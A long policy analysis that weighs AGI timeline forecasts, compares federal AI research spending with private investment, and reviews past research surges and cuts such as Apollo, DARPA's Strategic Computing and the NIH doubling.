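Benchmarks don't stay useful for long because models run out of room to improve on them. On a widely used test of general knowledge, the best score rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, close to the 90% that human experts get. Beyond that point, a much better model scores only slightly higher. Questions also leak into training data, and developers concentrate on the tests their customers follow.

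Harder tests are expensive. Timing two experts on each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would mean paying for 3,200 hours of skilled work. METR had so few long tasks early in 2026 that the 95% interval around its 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Longer independent tests would be a good use of public money.

Forecasts can also change the investment they are supposed to predict. If investors think AGI is close, they buy more chips, and the extra computing brings it closer. By 2025, the largest technology companies were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies making the boldest forecasts are often the ones spending the most. A company may also spend heavily because it fears falling behind a rival, so this spending is not necessarily strong evidence that the companies expect AGI.

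A forecast can also turn out wrong because people act on it. Lifland's group argues that its 2027 date makes a pause urgent, but if companies paused, that date would be wrong.

### A spread of probabilities

One way to combine the forecasts is to weight three views. The fast view follows the AI Futures Project, the middle view follows Metaculus, and the slow view follows the 2023 survey. The table shows the chance of AGI by each date if nobody deliberately slows development. AGI here means AI that can do nearly all desk work. Requiring robots that can also do physical work would move the dates later.

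| View | Weight | By end of 2028 | By end of 2032 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40% | 65% | 85% | 95% |
| Middle | 40% | 15% | 50% | 75% |
| Slow | 20% | 12% | 20% | 36% |
| **Weighted average** | | **34%** | **58%** | **75%** |

In round numbers, that is a 35% chance by the end of 2028, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 15% from 2033 to 2040, and 25% later or never.

Only some of these numbers come from the sources, and the rest, including the weights, are judgement. The fast row starts from the middle of the AI Futures Project's 35–65% range for the end of 2027. The middle row centres on Metaculus's median of 2033. The slow row follows a straight line between the survey's 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. The fast view gets a large weight because its authors' earlier scenario was closer to events than most forecasts were. Its weight would be larger if it didn't rely so heavily on one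 redacted study and if models didn't still do badly on work that needs judgement. The survey gets the least weight because it is old and because AI researchers' forecasts about mathematics were so inaccurate.

Others could reasonably choose different weights. Putting 20% on the fast view, 50% on the middle and 30% on the slow lowers the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 to 24%, while 60%, 30% and 10% raises it to 45%. The main estimate implies about a 40% chance of AGI before 2030, well above the 25% used earlier to illustrate the value of a race programme.

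By late 2028 several measurements should narrow this range:

- **Time horizons.** If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, AI will be completing tasks that take a person about two working years. At the older rate of seven months, it would be managing about 11 weeks.
- **Judgement.** Epoch and METR could repeat their tests with new tasks. If models met Epoch's employee standard on most of its work, the best current evidence against early AGI would be gone. If scores on checkable problems kept rising while these results barely moved, the slower views would look much better.
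- **AI research.** The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If the leading companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2028, that forecast will have clearly failed. Assessments like METR's at other companies would also show whether the acceleration extends beyond Anthropic.
- **Use at work.** Todd expects AI to help with 12% of work tasks by 2027. A much higher or lower figure would say little about when AGI will arrive but a lot about how soon the economy would feel it.

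If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, the weight on the fast view should fall from 40% to about 21%, because that view gave only a 35% chance that it would take longer than that. The chance of AGI in the following four years would be about 36%.

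## What public research money adds, and how long it takes to pay off

Federal agencies had about $4.2 billion for AI research in 2025. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta now invest that much about every two days. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined capital spending (on data centres, chips and other long-lasting assets) at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) forecasts that the 2026 total will be nearly three times the 2024 total.

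The companies that develop the leading models spend on a similar scale. Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*) and had an operating loss of $10.9 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*), so it must have spent around $21 billion.

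| Spending | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Federal AI research | All of fiscal 2025 | $4.2 billion |
| Federal AI research, if tripled | One year | $12.6 billion |
| Anthropic, all operating expenses | July–September 2026 | $17.5 billion |
| OpenAI, all operating expenses | July–September 2026 | About $21 billion |
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, capital spending | All of 2026, forecast | $720–740 billion |

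The company figures all include spending other than research, such as the cost of answering customers' requests. Adding the rows together would also count some data centres twice, because AI developers rent computing from the companies that build them. But the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. If only a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic spent in those three months went to research, that would be $3.8 billion, nearly as much as the federal government had for AI research in a year.

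### Could the federal budget change the pace of frontier AI?

Public research money probably does not make a difference through its amount alone. Tripling federal AI research would add $8.4 billion a year, a little over 1% of what the four companies expect to invest in 2026. The cut in the 2026 request, about $1.4 billion, equals roughly 14 hours of their spending. In October, Fitzgerald noted, Microsoft lowered its forecast for the year by $5 billion, more than the federal AI research budget, because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

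A $100 billion race programme would be noticeable but less decisive than it sounds, because the four companies spent about $96 billion more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025. They also can't always get all the computing they're willing to pay for. Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies, reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of higher-cost, short-term computing in the third quarter. If the government entered the same market with $100 billion, part of the money would raise prices or take chips from American companies that would have used them for similar work.

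Public money is more likely to change frontier AI when it funds research that companies neglect. The National Science Foundation funded early work on reinforcement learning, for example, but decades passed before chatbots benefited. Federal money also trains researchers whom companies later hire. Because both effects take years, a spending surge in 2027 would affect AI more in the late 2030s than in 2028. A pause would also have most of its effect later. It would do very little to slow today's companies and could leave the country with fewer researchers in the future.

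Comparing public with private spending is misleading in small fields, such as verifying how rivals use their AI chips, where a few million dollars makes a large difference.

### What followed past changes in research funding

Additionality is the research that happens only because the government paid for it. Suppose a grant covers a safety test that a company was about to pay for with its own money. If the company then spends that money on advertising, the grant has added no research. But if the test leads three companies to pursue a promising new idea, the grant has led to more research than it paid for.

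The economic effect of public research money is hard to measure because Congress often changes research budgets for reasons that also affect the economy. If it adds money during a recession, for example, the recovery that follows can look like a result of the research. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) tried to avoid this problem by reading the budget documents, committee reports and speeches behind 257 large changes in research funding at five agencies between 1947 and 2019. They set aside 46 changes made in response to the state of the economy, then estimated how the productivity of American businesses moved over the 15 years after the remaining changes.

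When Congress gave more to non-defence research, productivity barely changed for several years and then rose gradually. The gain became clear only after 8 to 15 years. An increase big enough to raise the government's stock of research by 1% eventually raised productivity by about 0.2%. (The stock is what the government has spent on research over the years, less an allowance for knowledge going out of date.)

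Some of that gain came from schools, roads and other infrastructure that states and cities built in the same period. After removing this part, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated that a 1% larger stock of non-defence research raises output by about 0.06%. The stock has averaged 3.9% of GDP, so an extra dollar of it adds roughly $1.50 to output each year (0.06 ÷ 0.039). Their own estimates of the return range from 150% to 300% in the first version of *The Returns to Government R&D* and from 140% to 210% in a version revised in December 2025. The exact figure therefore depends a good deal on the method, but all the estimates are high.

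Much of the delay comes before any discovery. Actual research spending hardly moved for the first six quarters after Congress acted and took about six years to peak. The number of researchers grew after three to eight years. The number of new PhDs in science and engineering rose clearly only after seven or eight years. That is roughly the delay to expect if agencies need a year or two to award the money and students then need five or six years to finish.

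For defence research, Fieldhouse and Mertens found little sign of a lasting productivity gain within 15 years, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. They suggest that secrecy slows the spread of military technology. About a fifth of federal AI research is in the War Department. This evidence gives little reason to expect an economic return from that share, but the military funds research mainly to defend the country.

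These results may not apply fully to AI, because NASA accounts for many of the largest changes in the data and rockets are very different from software. When Fieldhouse and Mertens left NASA out, the gain was about the same size and came somewhat sooner, but was less certain. AI research might pay off faster still, because people can copy software at almost no cost. The productivity figures also leave out some of what the public would be paying for, such as safety research that prevents a disaster.

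### Switching off research for a year

*A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2020) finds a high return using a different method. If the United States stopped all research and development for one year, then resumed where it left off, it would save one year's research costs, about 2.7% of GDP. But it would reach every later level of productivity a year late, so incomes would be about 1.8% lower in every year from then on.

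Economists discount the future to compare a permanent loss with a one-off saving. At a discount rate of 5% a year, losing 1.8% of GDP forever is as bad as losing 36% of one year's GDP now (1.8 ÷ 0.05). Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives a benefit of about $13.30 for every dollar of research.

That figure assumes the benefits arrive at once. Drawing on earlier studies, Jones and Summers used delays of about three years for product development, six for applied research and 20 for basic research. Weighted by what the country spends on each, the average is 6.5 years, which lowers the benefit to $9.60. With a 20-year delay for everything, it is $4.90. Because many ideas are useful only once a company has built them into new equipment, they also made an estimate that counts the cost of the equipment but includes no delay. That lowers the benefit to between $4.00 and $5.30.

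Congress has to decide whether to spend the next dollar, but Jones and Summers calculated the average return on all research. That average includes the best ideas, which someone might have funded anyway. They also combined public and private research, so their approach can't show whether government research does better or worse than the average, as Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*. The study of appropriations is more useful here because it follows actual changes in public budgets, though few of those changes were as large as a tripling.

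The two studies make a strong case that the country spends too little on non-defence research in general, but neither shows that AI is the best field for additional spending. If AI research follows the usual pattern, money that Congress provides in 2027 would begin to raise productivity noticeably in about 2035.

### Does public money attract private research?

Defence budgets help isolate the effect of public research money because they often rise for military reasons unrelated to how promising an industry is. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) used changes in defence spending to study industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and firms in France. When government-funded research in an industry or firm grew by 10%, privately funded research there grew by 5% to 6%. The extra private research then raised productivity. The study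 allowed for a lag between public funding and private research, but its main result doesn't measure how many years productivity takes to respond.

Applying that percentage to AI would be a mistake. Suppose American companies spend $100 billion a year on AI research. A 10% increase in federal AI research spending costs about $420 million. If private research then grew by 5% to 6%, companies would add $12 to $14 for every extra public dollar, which isn't believable. The estimate makes more sense for industries in which the government pays for a large share of the research.

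Fieldhouse and Mertens found that an extra dollar of federal non-defence research was followed by at most 20 cents of extra private research. For defence research, the figure reached 85 cents after about five years, but private research later fell by a similar amount. At 20 cents per dollar, an $8.4 billion surge would bring in less than $1.7 billion of private money. Public money therefore seems to add research without driving private research away, but a small public programme is unlikely to set off a much larger private one.

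### Higher pay or more research

Public money can also raise researchers' salaries instead of funding more research. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) argues that the number of scientists responds slowly to pay because training takes years. When the government spends more, it therefore bids for many of the same people. In an extreme case, a 20% larger budget would raise everyone's pay by 20% and produce no extra research.

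Goolsbee found in American wage data that government research spending significantly raised scientists' pay, particularly for those close to defence work, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. As a result, the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. Companies outside the programmes also had to pay more, so some did less research. If the same correction applied to AI, an $8.4 billion surge would achieve as much as the usual estimates imply for $5.6 billion to $6.5 billion.

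This correction applies more to some studies than to others. Moretti and colleagues measured private research by what companies spent on it, so some of the 5% to 6% increase they found could be higher pay, although the productivity gains suggest that it wasn't all pay. Fieldhouse and Mertens compared public money with the productivity that followed, so their estimate already reflects any money that went to higher pay. Reducing that estimate would count the pay effect twice.

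The government was a dominant employer in the defence physics market Goolsbee studied, but it is a minor employer of AI researchers today. A few billion federal dollars are unlikely to raise salaries further when companies with hundreds of billions to spend have already bid them up. But the government has to pay those salaries or go without the researchers.

Goolsbee's argument is much stronger for narrow specialties. If Congress multiplied funding for verification tenfold in one year, most of the money would go toward hiring the 50 or so people who already work on it. They might get large raises, or leave one public project for another. It would be better to increase the funding over several years and pay researchers from nearby fields, such as chip design and cybersecurity, to retrain. The supply of researchers eventually grows, as the later rise in PhDs shows, but a three-year surge in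 funding would end before most of the students it attracted graduated.

Computing power has become a second scarce input. A university team may now spend most of its grant on chips, and Anthropic says it pays significantly more for short-term computing than for computing under long-term contracts. An agency that rushes to spend its money before the fiscal year ends would probably pay the higher short-term price.

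### Fast and slow spending

Some public spending can be useful long before it could affect national productivity. The first three rows below are judgements based on what each kind of work involves, and the other rows come from the two studies.

| Kind of spending | Time before it is useful | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Testing existing AI models | Months to two years | Hiring testers and getting access to models |
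| Securing models and data centres | One to two years, longer for new buildings | Construction and specialist staff |
| Computing time for researchers | Within a year if rented | Price and available capacity |
| Applied research | About six years | Turning results into products |
| Doctoral training | Seven to eight years | The length of a PhD |
| Basic research | About 20 years | Other researchers have to build on it |

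The National AI Research Resource pilot spent money quickly because it gave people access to existing computers. An agency that ordered a new supercomputer would have had to wait for it to be built.

Even fast programmes must wait for funding, which can take more than a year through the usual budget process. Congress can avoid further delay by giving the money to a centre that already has staff and contracts.

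The distinction is also less clear than it looks in a table. A PhD student can discover a serious flaw in a model in their first year, and a basic result about how models work might help testers within months. The 20-year figure is an average for the effect of basic research on the economy, so it is a poor guide to the quickest cases.

### If AGI comes before the payoff

Suppose a research programme pays off after eight years, and there is a 60% chance that AGI arrives sooner. The chance that the payoff comes before AGI is then only 40%. For a one-year programme, such as testing models before release, that chance would be 95% if AGI had a 5% chance of arriving first.

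If work that AGI overtakes is worth nothing, the slow programme needs about 2.4 times the potential benefit per dollar to match the fast one (95 ÷ 40). Short timelines therefore favour fast-acting spending and weaken the case for slow research, but they aren't a reason to spend more on research in general.

The 60% is close to what the weighted forecasts in the previous section imply for the next eight years. The 5% is lower than those forecasts imply, since they put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at roughly 25%. Using 25% instead lowers the fast programme's figure from 95% to 75%, which is still almost twice the slow programme's. The figure for basic research with a 20-year delay would be at most 25%.

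Research overtaken by AGI might still have some value. AGI might quickly repeat a half-finished project in materials science, leaving little to show for the public money. But people trained to understand AI could be more valuable after AGI arrives, since someone would have to check what it was doing. If overtaken work kept half its value, the slow programme's figure would rise to 70% and the fast one's to 97.5%, so the slow programme would need to be only 1.4 times as good as the fast one to match it.

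It might easily be that much better, since basic research can be useful for generations, while a test designed for this year's models may be obsolete in two years. Nobody has measured the return on AI testing as Fieldhouse and Mertens measured the return on research, so the example can't settle how to divide a budget. It does show that a slow programme has to justify its delay, and that this gets harder as the timeline gets shorter.

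### Whether AI will shorten the delay

All these delays come from a period when people did the research. AI agents can now do some of it in days, so the old figures may be too long, by an amount that depends on which steps take up the most time.

In the eight-year programme, money might take a year and a half to reach researchers, the research three years, and development and adoption by other people another three and a half. Lifland's group estimates that AI already makes AI progress about 1.7 times as fast. At that speed, the research would take 1.8 years and the whole programme 6.8. Even if AI made research ten times as fast, the programme would take 5.3 years, because Congress, the agencies and the customers would still take as long as before.

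Under the weighted forecasts, cutting the delay from eight years to 5.3 would raise the chance that the research pays off before AGI from about 40% to about 46%. This assumes that the date of AGI wouldn't change, but it probably would. If AI made AI research ten times as fast, companies with far more computing power than any university would use that speedup to build stronger models, and AGI would arrive sooner. The gain might be larger for research in biology or energy, except where the work depends on slow experiments or clinical trials.

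AI could change how much research funding goes into researchers' pay more than it changes how long the research takes to bring benefits. If a small team with enough computing can do what used to take a large one, the number of trained researchers limits progress less, and extra money buys more research. That would strengthen the case for public computing and weaken the case for training many more PhD students in skills that AI is learning quickly. It would not weaken the case for training them to judge which problems matter, because current models still do that poorly.

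### How to find out

Congress could use the National AI Research Resource to measure directly how much research public money adds. Researchers request more computing than the resource has, so the National Science Foundation could choose by lottery among applications of similar quality. Comparing the winners' research with the losers' after two years would show how much the computing had added. If the losers had found computing elsewhere and done just as much research, expanding the resource would be hard to justify.

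To show whether a surge was buying more research or just higher pay, agencies would need to report the number of researchers they supported, average pay and hours of computing alongside the dollars spent. If spending on AI testing rose by 50% but the number of testers rose by only 5%, that would be the problem Goolsbee described, with the money going to higher pay. To show which programmes are fast, agencies could also record when Congress provided the money, when the first researcher started work and when somebody outside the project first used a result.

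Companies could help by separating the computing they use for research from the computing that serves customers, and by reporting which publicly funded tests and methods they adopt. Even a federal programme that is tiny next to their budgets might matter if three leading developers changed their models because of its findings.

This kind of experiment can't settle the value of basic research in time. If it began in 2027, it wouldn't show whether a 20-year investment had paid off until the 2040s, and the weighted forecasts give a 75% chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2040.

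## What earlier surges and cuts in federal research spending led to

The federal government has spent very large sums on research several times before, usually because of a war, a foreign rival or a price shock. Supporters of a surge in AI spending tend to cite the atomic bomb and the moon landings, both of which succeeded. AI's own history is less encouraging, since it includes a surge that missed its main goal and two cuts whose effects historians still dispute.

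### The atomic bomb and the moon

President Roosevelt tentatively approved work on an atomic bomb in January 1942, when scientists feared that Germany might build one first. Nobody knew which way of making the fuel would work, so the Army pursued two at once, enriching uranium in Tennessee and producing plutonium in Washington state. The original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, the project had cost $2.2 billion by 1946, about 15 times the estimate.

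Apollo cost $19.4 billion between 1960 and 1973. Its main goal was to land Americans on the moon and bring them home safely, which astronauts first did in July 1969. The Congressional Research Service compares the Manhattan Project and Apollo with energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s, which most people consider less successful. The last row of the table adds AI research for scale, using federal spending of about $7 trillion and GDP of about $30 trillion in 2025.

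| Programme | Peak share of federal spending | Peak share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy technology research | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| *Federal AI research, 2025* | *0.06%* | *0.014%* |

A programme that took 0.4% of GDP today would cost about $120 billion a year, nearly 30 times what agencies had for AI research in 2025. The 2021 commission's $32 billion target would take only about 0.1%, the same share as energy research at its peak.

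Besides being large, the two successful projects, Manhattan and Apollo, each had a result that anyone could check and the government as the only customer. According to a 2010 paper quoted in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?*, neither project needed large numbers of people and companies to adopt what it produced. Energy research, by contrast, had several goals, some of which conflicted, and its products had to sell.

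AGI is more like energy in both respects, because people disagree about what would count as AGI and most of its users would be outside government. A Manhattan-style programme to build it would therefore lack two of the original's main advantages. Some smaller AI projects do have them. If the government wanted a highly secure data centre for sensitive models, for example, it could specify what it needed, test the result and use it.

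The original Manhattan Project was mostly construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* puts the two fuel sites at around 80% of the cost and Los Alamos, the centre of the scientific work, at 4%. In AI development, companies already pay for construction on a huge scale.

### DARPA's attempt to build machine intelligence

The closest precedent for a federal AI surge is the Strategic Computing Initiative, in which DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993 to try to build machines that could see, hear, speak and think like people. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is the fullest account. DARPA commissioned the history but later withdrew its support, and some of the book's best sources were documents from former officials' garages and attics.

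Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to develop better chips, new kinds of computer and AI software together, then see what they made possible. He thought research was too unpredictable for detailed promises, but DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, believed Congress would not fund the work without them. So DARPA promised the Army a driverless vehicle, the Air Force a computerised assistant for pilots and the Navy software for planning battles. Cooper seems to have known how uncertain these projects were but thought he had to make such promises to get a larger budget, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot’s Associate, and Battle Management*.

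The plan needed several inventions to arrive at about the same time, but two of the most important didn't. Computer vision was too unreliable for the driverless vehicle, and researchers failed to build a general-purpose expert system, meaning software that could apply specialists' rules to many kinds of problem. Kahn and Cooper left in 1985, budget cuts followed, and officials tried at least eight ways of managing the programme over its life. DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant, and by the early 1990s it was pursuing faster computers instead of machine intelligence.

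A good deal of the initiative's work survived. Work on speech recognition and on understanding written language met or exceeded the goals set in 1983. The Navy got two useful planning systems, and researchers showed that computers with very large numbers of processors could do practical work. Roland and Shiman also repeat, without testing it, a claim that one logistics program, DART, contributed enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything DARPA had spent on AI during the initiative.

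Roland and Shiman's explanation for the failure is that managers can coordinate a project like Apollo when all its parts exist or are within reach, but DARPA's researchers still had to invent theirs and could not schedule the inventions. AI today falls between the two. Models already work, and developers can improve them with more computing, so a crash programme would start with far more than DARPA had in 1983. But nobody knows how to give models the judgement they lacked in Epoch AI's tests, or how to control systems much more capable than people, so a government could not set a completion date for either, as it could for a data centre.

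The initiative also illustrates how a surge can have a sensible goal and still spend most of its money too early. Gwern, in *ARPA and SCI*, suggests that the results were mixed because many of the goals were premature. Driverless vehicles, for example, turned out to be possible, but only decades after DARPA had promised one.

Many in Congress had supported the programme as an answer to Japan's Fifth Generation computing project. The American lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew over the decade. Roland and Shiman give the programme some of the credit, but even some of its supporters thought Japan had been on the wrong track from the start. The existence of Japan's project had been poor evidence that Japan was about to overtake the United States.

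### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

In 1980, after the second oil shock in about six years, Congress made a larger bet by creating the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help companies turn coal and oil shale into substitutes for petroleum and natural gas. The law set production targets equivalent to 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. Congress allotted the programme $88 billion, with just under $20 billion available immediately. "The Death of Synfuels", published in *Resources* by Hans Landsberg of the research institute Resources for the Future, reviewed what went wrong.

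The targets were unrealistic. Meeting the first one required building ten plants within seven years, each producing 50,000 barrels a day. Nobody had built such a plant, and the technology was untested. Each would have cost $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion, or $35 billion to $45 billion for all ten. Landsberg thought Congress should have made learning the main goal, because a production target pushed managers towards big plants before anyone knew how well they would work. He thought the managers acted like investment bankers checking whether borrowers were creditworthy.

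The economists Joskow and Pindyck, in *Synthetic Fuels*, had questioned the subsidies before Congress passed the law. The projects depended on oil staying expensive, and companies abandoned them when prices began to fall in 1982. Congress cut the Synthetic Fuels Corporation's spending authority by nearly half in 1984 and then voted to close it in April 1986, although the original law had barred closing it before September 1992.

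A few projects went ahead. A plant in California made gas from coal and burned it cleanly to generate electricity, with help from a $120 million price guarantee. In North Dakota, the Energy Department had guaranteed a $1.5 billion loan for a gas plant, but the private owners abandoned the project, leaving the department with a plant that nobody wanted to buy.

Under a price guarantee, the government pays only if the plant produces something, but under a loan guarantee it can lose money on a plant that nobody can run at a profit. The Special Competitive Studies Project's proposed infrastructure bank would take the same kind of risk as a loan guarantee, so a fall in demand for computing could leave taxpayers with unwanted data centres.

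A race programme would also depend heavily on one forecast, as the synthetic fuels programme did. If AGI came much later than expected, the programme's chips would be obsolete long before anyone needed them.

### Doubling the health research budget

Congress set out to double the budget of the National Institutes of Health. The budget grew from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, a 66% increase after adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research. Congress then nearly froze it, and by 2007 inflation had reduced its value by 10.9%. The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen examined the consequences in *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2008).

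Freeman and Van Reenen found no dramatic increase in high-quality research after the NIH budget doubled. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept rising at much the same steady rate as before. It's hard to know what would have happened without the doubling, but they think gradual growth would probably have produced more for the same money.

One reason is that costs tend to rise faster than the rate of expansion. Many economic models assume that the cost of adjusting rises with the square of the increase. Adding ten units of research in one year would then have an adjustment cost of 100 (10²), while adding two units a year for five years would have a total adjustment cost of 20 (5 × 2²). The formula is a simplification, but laboratories do have to find staff, space and equipment quickly when budgets jump.

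The larger problem came when funding stopped growing. During the doubling, laboratories had taken on many more postdoctoral researchers, who were now looking for permanent jobs and grants. Between 2003 and 2006 the institutes cut the number of new awards by 20%, but applications kept rising because worried scientists applied more often. By 2007 successful applicants were submitting about two proposals for each award.

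Freeman and Van Reenen's own figures show a 66% rise followed by a 10.9% fall, which left the budget almost 50% above its starting level. This contradicts their statement that the fall largely undid the increase. Young scientists suffered mainly because the number of people competing for funding had grown even more than the funding. Some of their difficulties had also begun much earlier. The average age at which scientists won their first major independent grant rose from about 35 in 1970 to nearly 43 in 2005.

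The National Institutes of Health dominate funding for American biomedical research, so scientists who lose their support may not find it elsewhere. AI researchers usually have other options. If Congress expanded funding for university AI research and then froze it, many young researchers would join companies. They would suffer less than the biologists did, but the public would lose the independent researchers it had paid to train.

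The speed of budget growth also matters. The health budget grew by about 14% a year before adjusting for inflation. Tripling federal AI research spending in three years would require growth of 44% a year, and the 2021 commission's path required 100% a year.

### Two cuts to AI research

In a 1966 report, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a group of scientists, advised the American government that its research on machine translation had been a poor investment. The committee counted some $20 million in agency spending over ten years, though Hutchins (1996), in a history of the report titled *ALPAC*, thinks only $12 million to $13 million went to translation research in the United States. The committee found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation. There was also no shortage of translators, since one government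 service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in a typical month.

Substantial American funding for machine translation then stopped for about 20 years. The committee had considered only the government's need to read Russian documents, not what businesses might want from translation. Its chairman, John Pierce, wrote a letter urging the National Science Foundation to support research on computers and language on a reasonably large scale, but the letter did not restore funding for machine translation.

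There is mixed evidence that the cut delayed progress. Ten years later, the linguist Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, noted that the translation systems still in use relied on research nearly 20 years old. Hutchins writes that interest in the subject became almost shameful, which must have discouraged some able people. But Troike also called the cut "timely", because the programmes had largely run out of ideas that the available technology could support. Several projects had ended before the report, and two continued into the 1970s. Today's translation systems learn from enormous collections of text, using computing power that nobody had in 1966, so steady funding would probably have brought them forward by much less than 20 years.

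The cut also saved little, since spending had been only $1 million to $2 million a year. Even a modest delay in a technology that billions of people now use could easily have cost more than the government saved.

The second famous cut was in Britain, where the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI in 1972 for the Science Research Council, which funded university research. He worked on the review for 39 days. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he approved of factory automation and of using computers to study the brain, but dismissed research aimed at AI for its own sake. Many people blame his report, published in 1973, for a sharp slowdown in the field. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had steered Lighthill towards its own views before he began.

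It is less clear whether AI as a whole slowed down. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that the field grew steadily in the 1970s. An "AI winter" is a period when funding and interest collapse. Haigh notes that membership of the main American computing society's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Membership is a weak measure of research, since people can join without having a grant. Kahn also believed that American budget cuts in the mid-1970s had starved talented researchers of money. But the membership figures are hard to reconcile with a worldwide collapse.

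Britain probably lost ground in AI. Roger Needham, a computer scientist who had broadly agreed with Lighthill in 1973, co-wrote a review in 1982 that recommended significantly more staff and better facilities for AI at Edinburgh. Lighthill, who had an interest in defending his own work, replied that his report had helped Edinburgh by forcing it to reorganise.

In a later column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes the longest slump, which lasted two decades and followed a government-funded bubble in expert systems during the 1980s. The slump had some benefit, because researchers who lost faith in the dominant approach became more open to others. A cut can therefore lead a field to abandon a bad idea, but it damages the field if researchers leave as well.

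### How far the comparisons hold

People remember the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they worked, so these two projects are a poor guide to how often such programmes succeed. Roland and Shiman suggest that DARPA may fail in 85% of what it attempts, which is normal for an agency that looks for rare, valuable successes. The failures and cuts described here are also a selected sample, because each interested someone enough to write about it, and few people write about a research budget that grows by 5% a year for 20 years.

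| Case | Closest similarity to AI now | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project and Apollo | Fear that a rival will get there first | Clear goal, and government the only customer |
| Strategic Computing | AI research, with some parts still to be invented | AI now works well enough to sell |
| Synthetic fuels | Large spending based on one uncertain forecast | Companies left when prices fell, while AI companies are still investing more |
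| Health research | Depends on training people for years | Few large employers outside government funding |
| Cuts of 1966 and 1973 | Officials judging a field by its recent results | Progress had disappointed its sponsors |

Private spending did not exceed public spending by anything like today's margin in any of these cases, so two of the earlier outcomes are unlikely to recur. A federal surge couldn't inflate an AI bubble by itself, and a federal cut couldn't start an AI winter while companies kept spending.

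Private investors could start a downturn in research funding by pulling back. Senator's *Implications for AI Research* compares the expert-systems boom with the current one and notes that a commercial bust also reduces research funding. If investors retreated, universities and national laboratories could hire people and rent computing much more cheaply than now. Steady public funding would be worth more then than during the boom, and a temporary increase would probably buy more research than the same increase today. But Congress would have to spend more on AI while the technology looked disappointing, which it has rarely been willing to do.

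### Growth, targets and stopping

The experience of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) suggests that there is a limit to how fast grants and training should grow, though nobody has established that limit. Federal AI research spending would triple in about five years if it grew 25% a year, and in a little over eight years at the NIH's rate of 14%. Even 14% growth caused trouble when it stopped suddenly, so Congress should decide what will follow an increase before the increase begins. This concern applies less to rented computing, because an agency can stop renting it without ending researchers' careers.

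Large projects need a testable target and a customer who wants the result. A device that lets inspectors tell whether a data centre is training a new model would meet both requirements, while "Lead the world in AI" meets neither. Basic research can't meet these requirements and shouldn't have to. Its managers do better to support several approaches at once, as the Army did when it didn't know which atomic bomb fuel would work.

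Stopping is easier when each commitment is small. Stephen Squires, who managed much of Strategic Computing, gave promising ideas small budgets and increased them only as the technology proved workable on a larger scale. Roland and Shiman consider this staged funding arguably the most successful of the programme's management schemes. DARPA was much worse at admitting failure. It gradually stopped talking about its original goal, and Congress never demanded a full account of the $1 billion. A new AI programme could avoid this by paying for an independent review from the start and publishing the results.

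Congress's power to stop a program also makes it harder to promise researchers steady support. Congress closed the Synthetic Fuels Corporation more than six years before the law allowed and cancelled money it had already provided, so a multi-year funding plan for AI could end just as abruptly. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a little to each grant for universities to save in a fund that would support researchers when budgets level off. A later Congress would find that money harder to take back because the universities would already hold it.

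## Whether slowing down would hand China the lead

The usual objection to slowing down on AI is that China would take the lead. Similar fears of foreign rivals drove several past surges in research spending. Whether the objection is right depends on what the United States slows down, because pausing federal research spending would affect China's chances very differently from pausing AI development.

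A spending pause would hardly affect the race with China for the next few years, because companies invest far more than the government and a shortage of trained researchers would take years to appear. The exception is work that companies can't do for the government, such as judging how good Chinese models are. In July 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3, probably the most capable Chinese model at the time. They judged it about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. A pause that weakened the centre could leave officials unsure whether the United States was still ahead.

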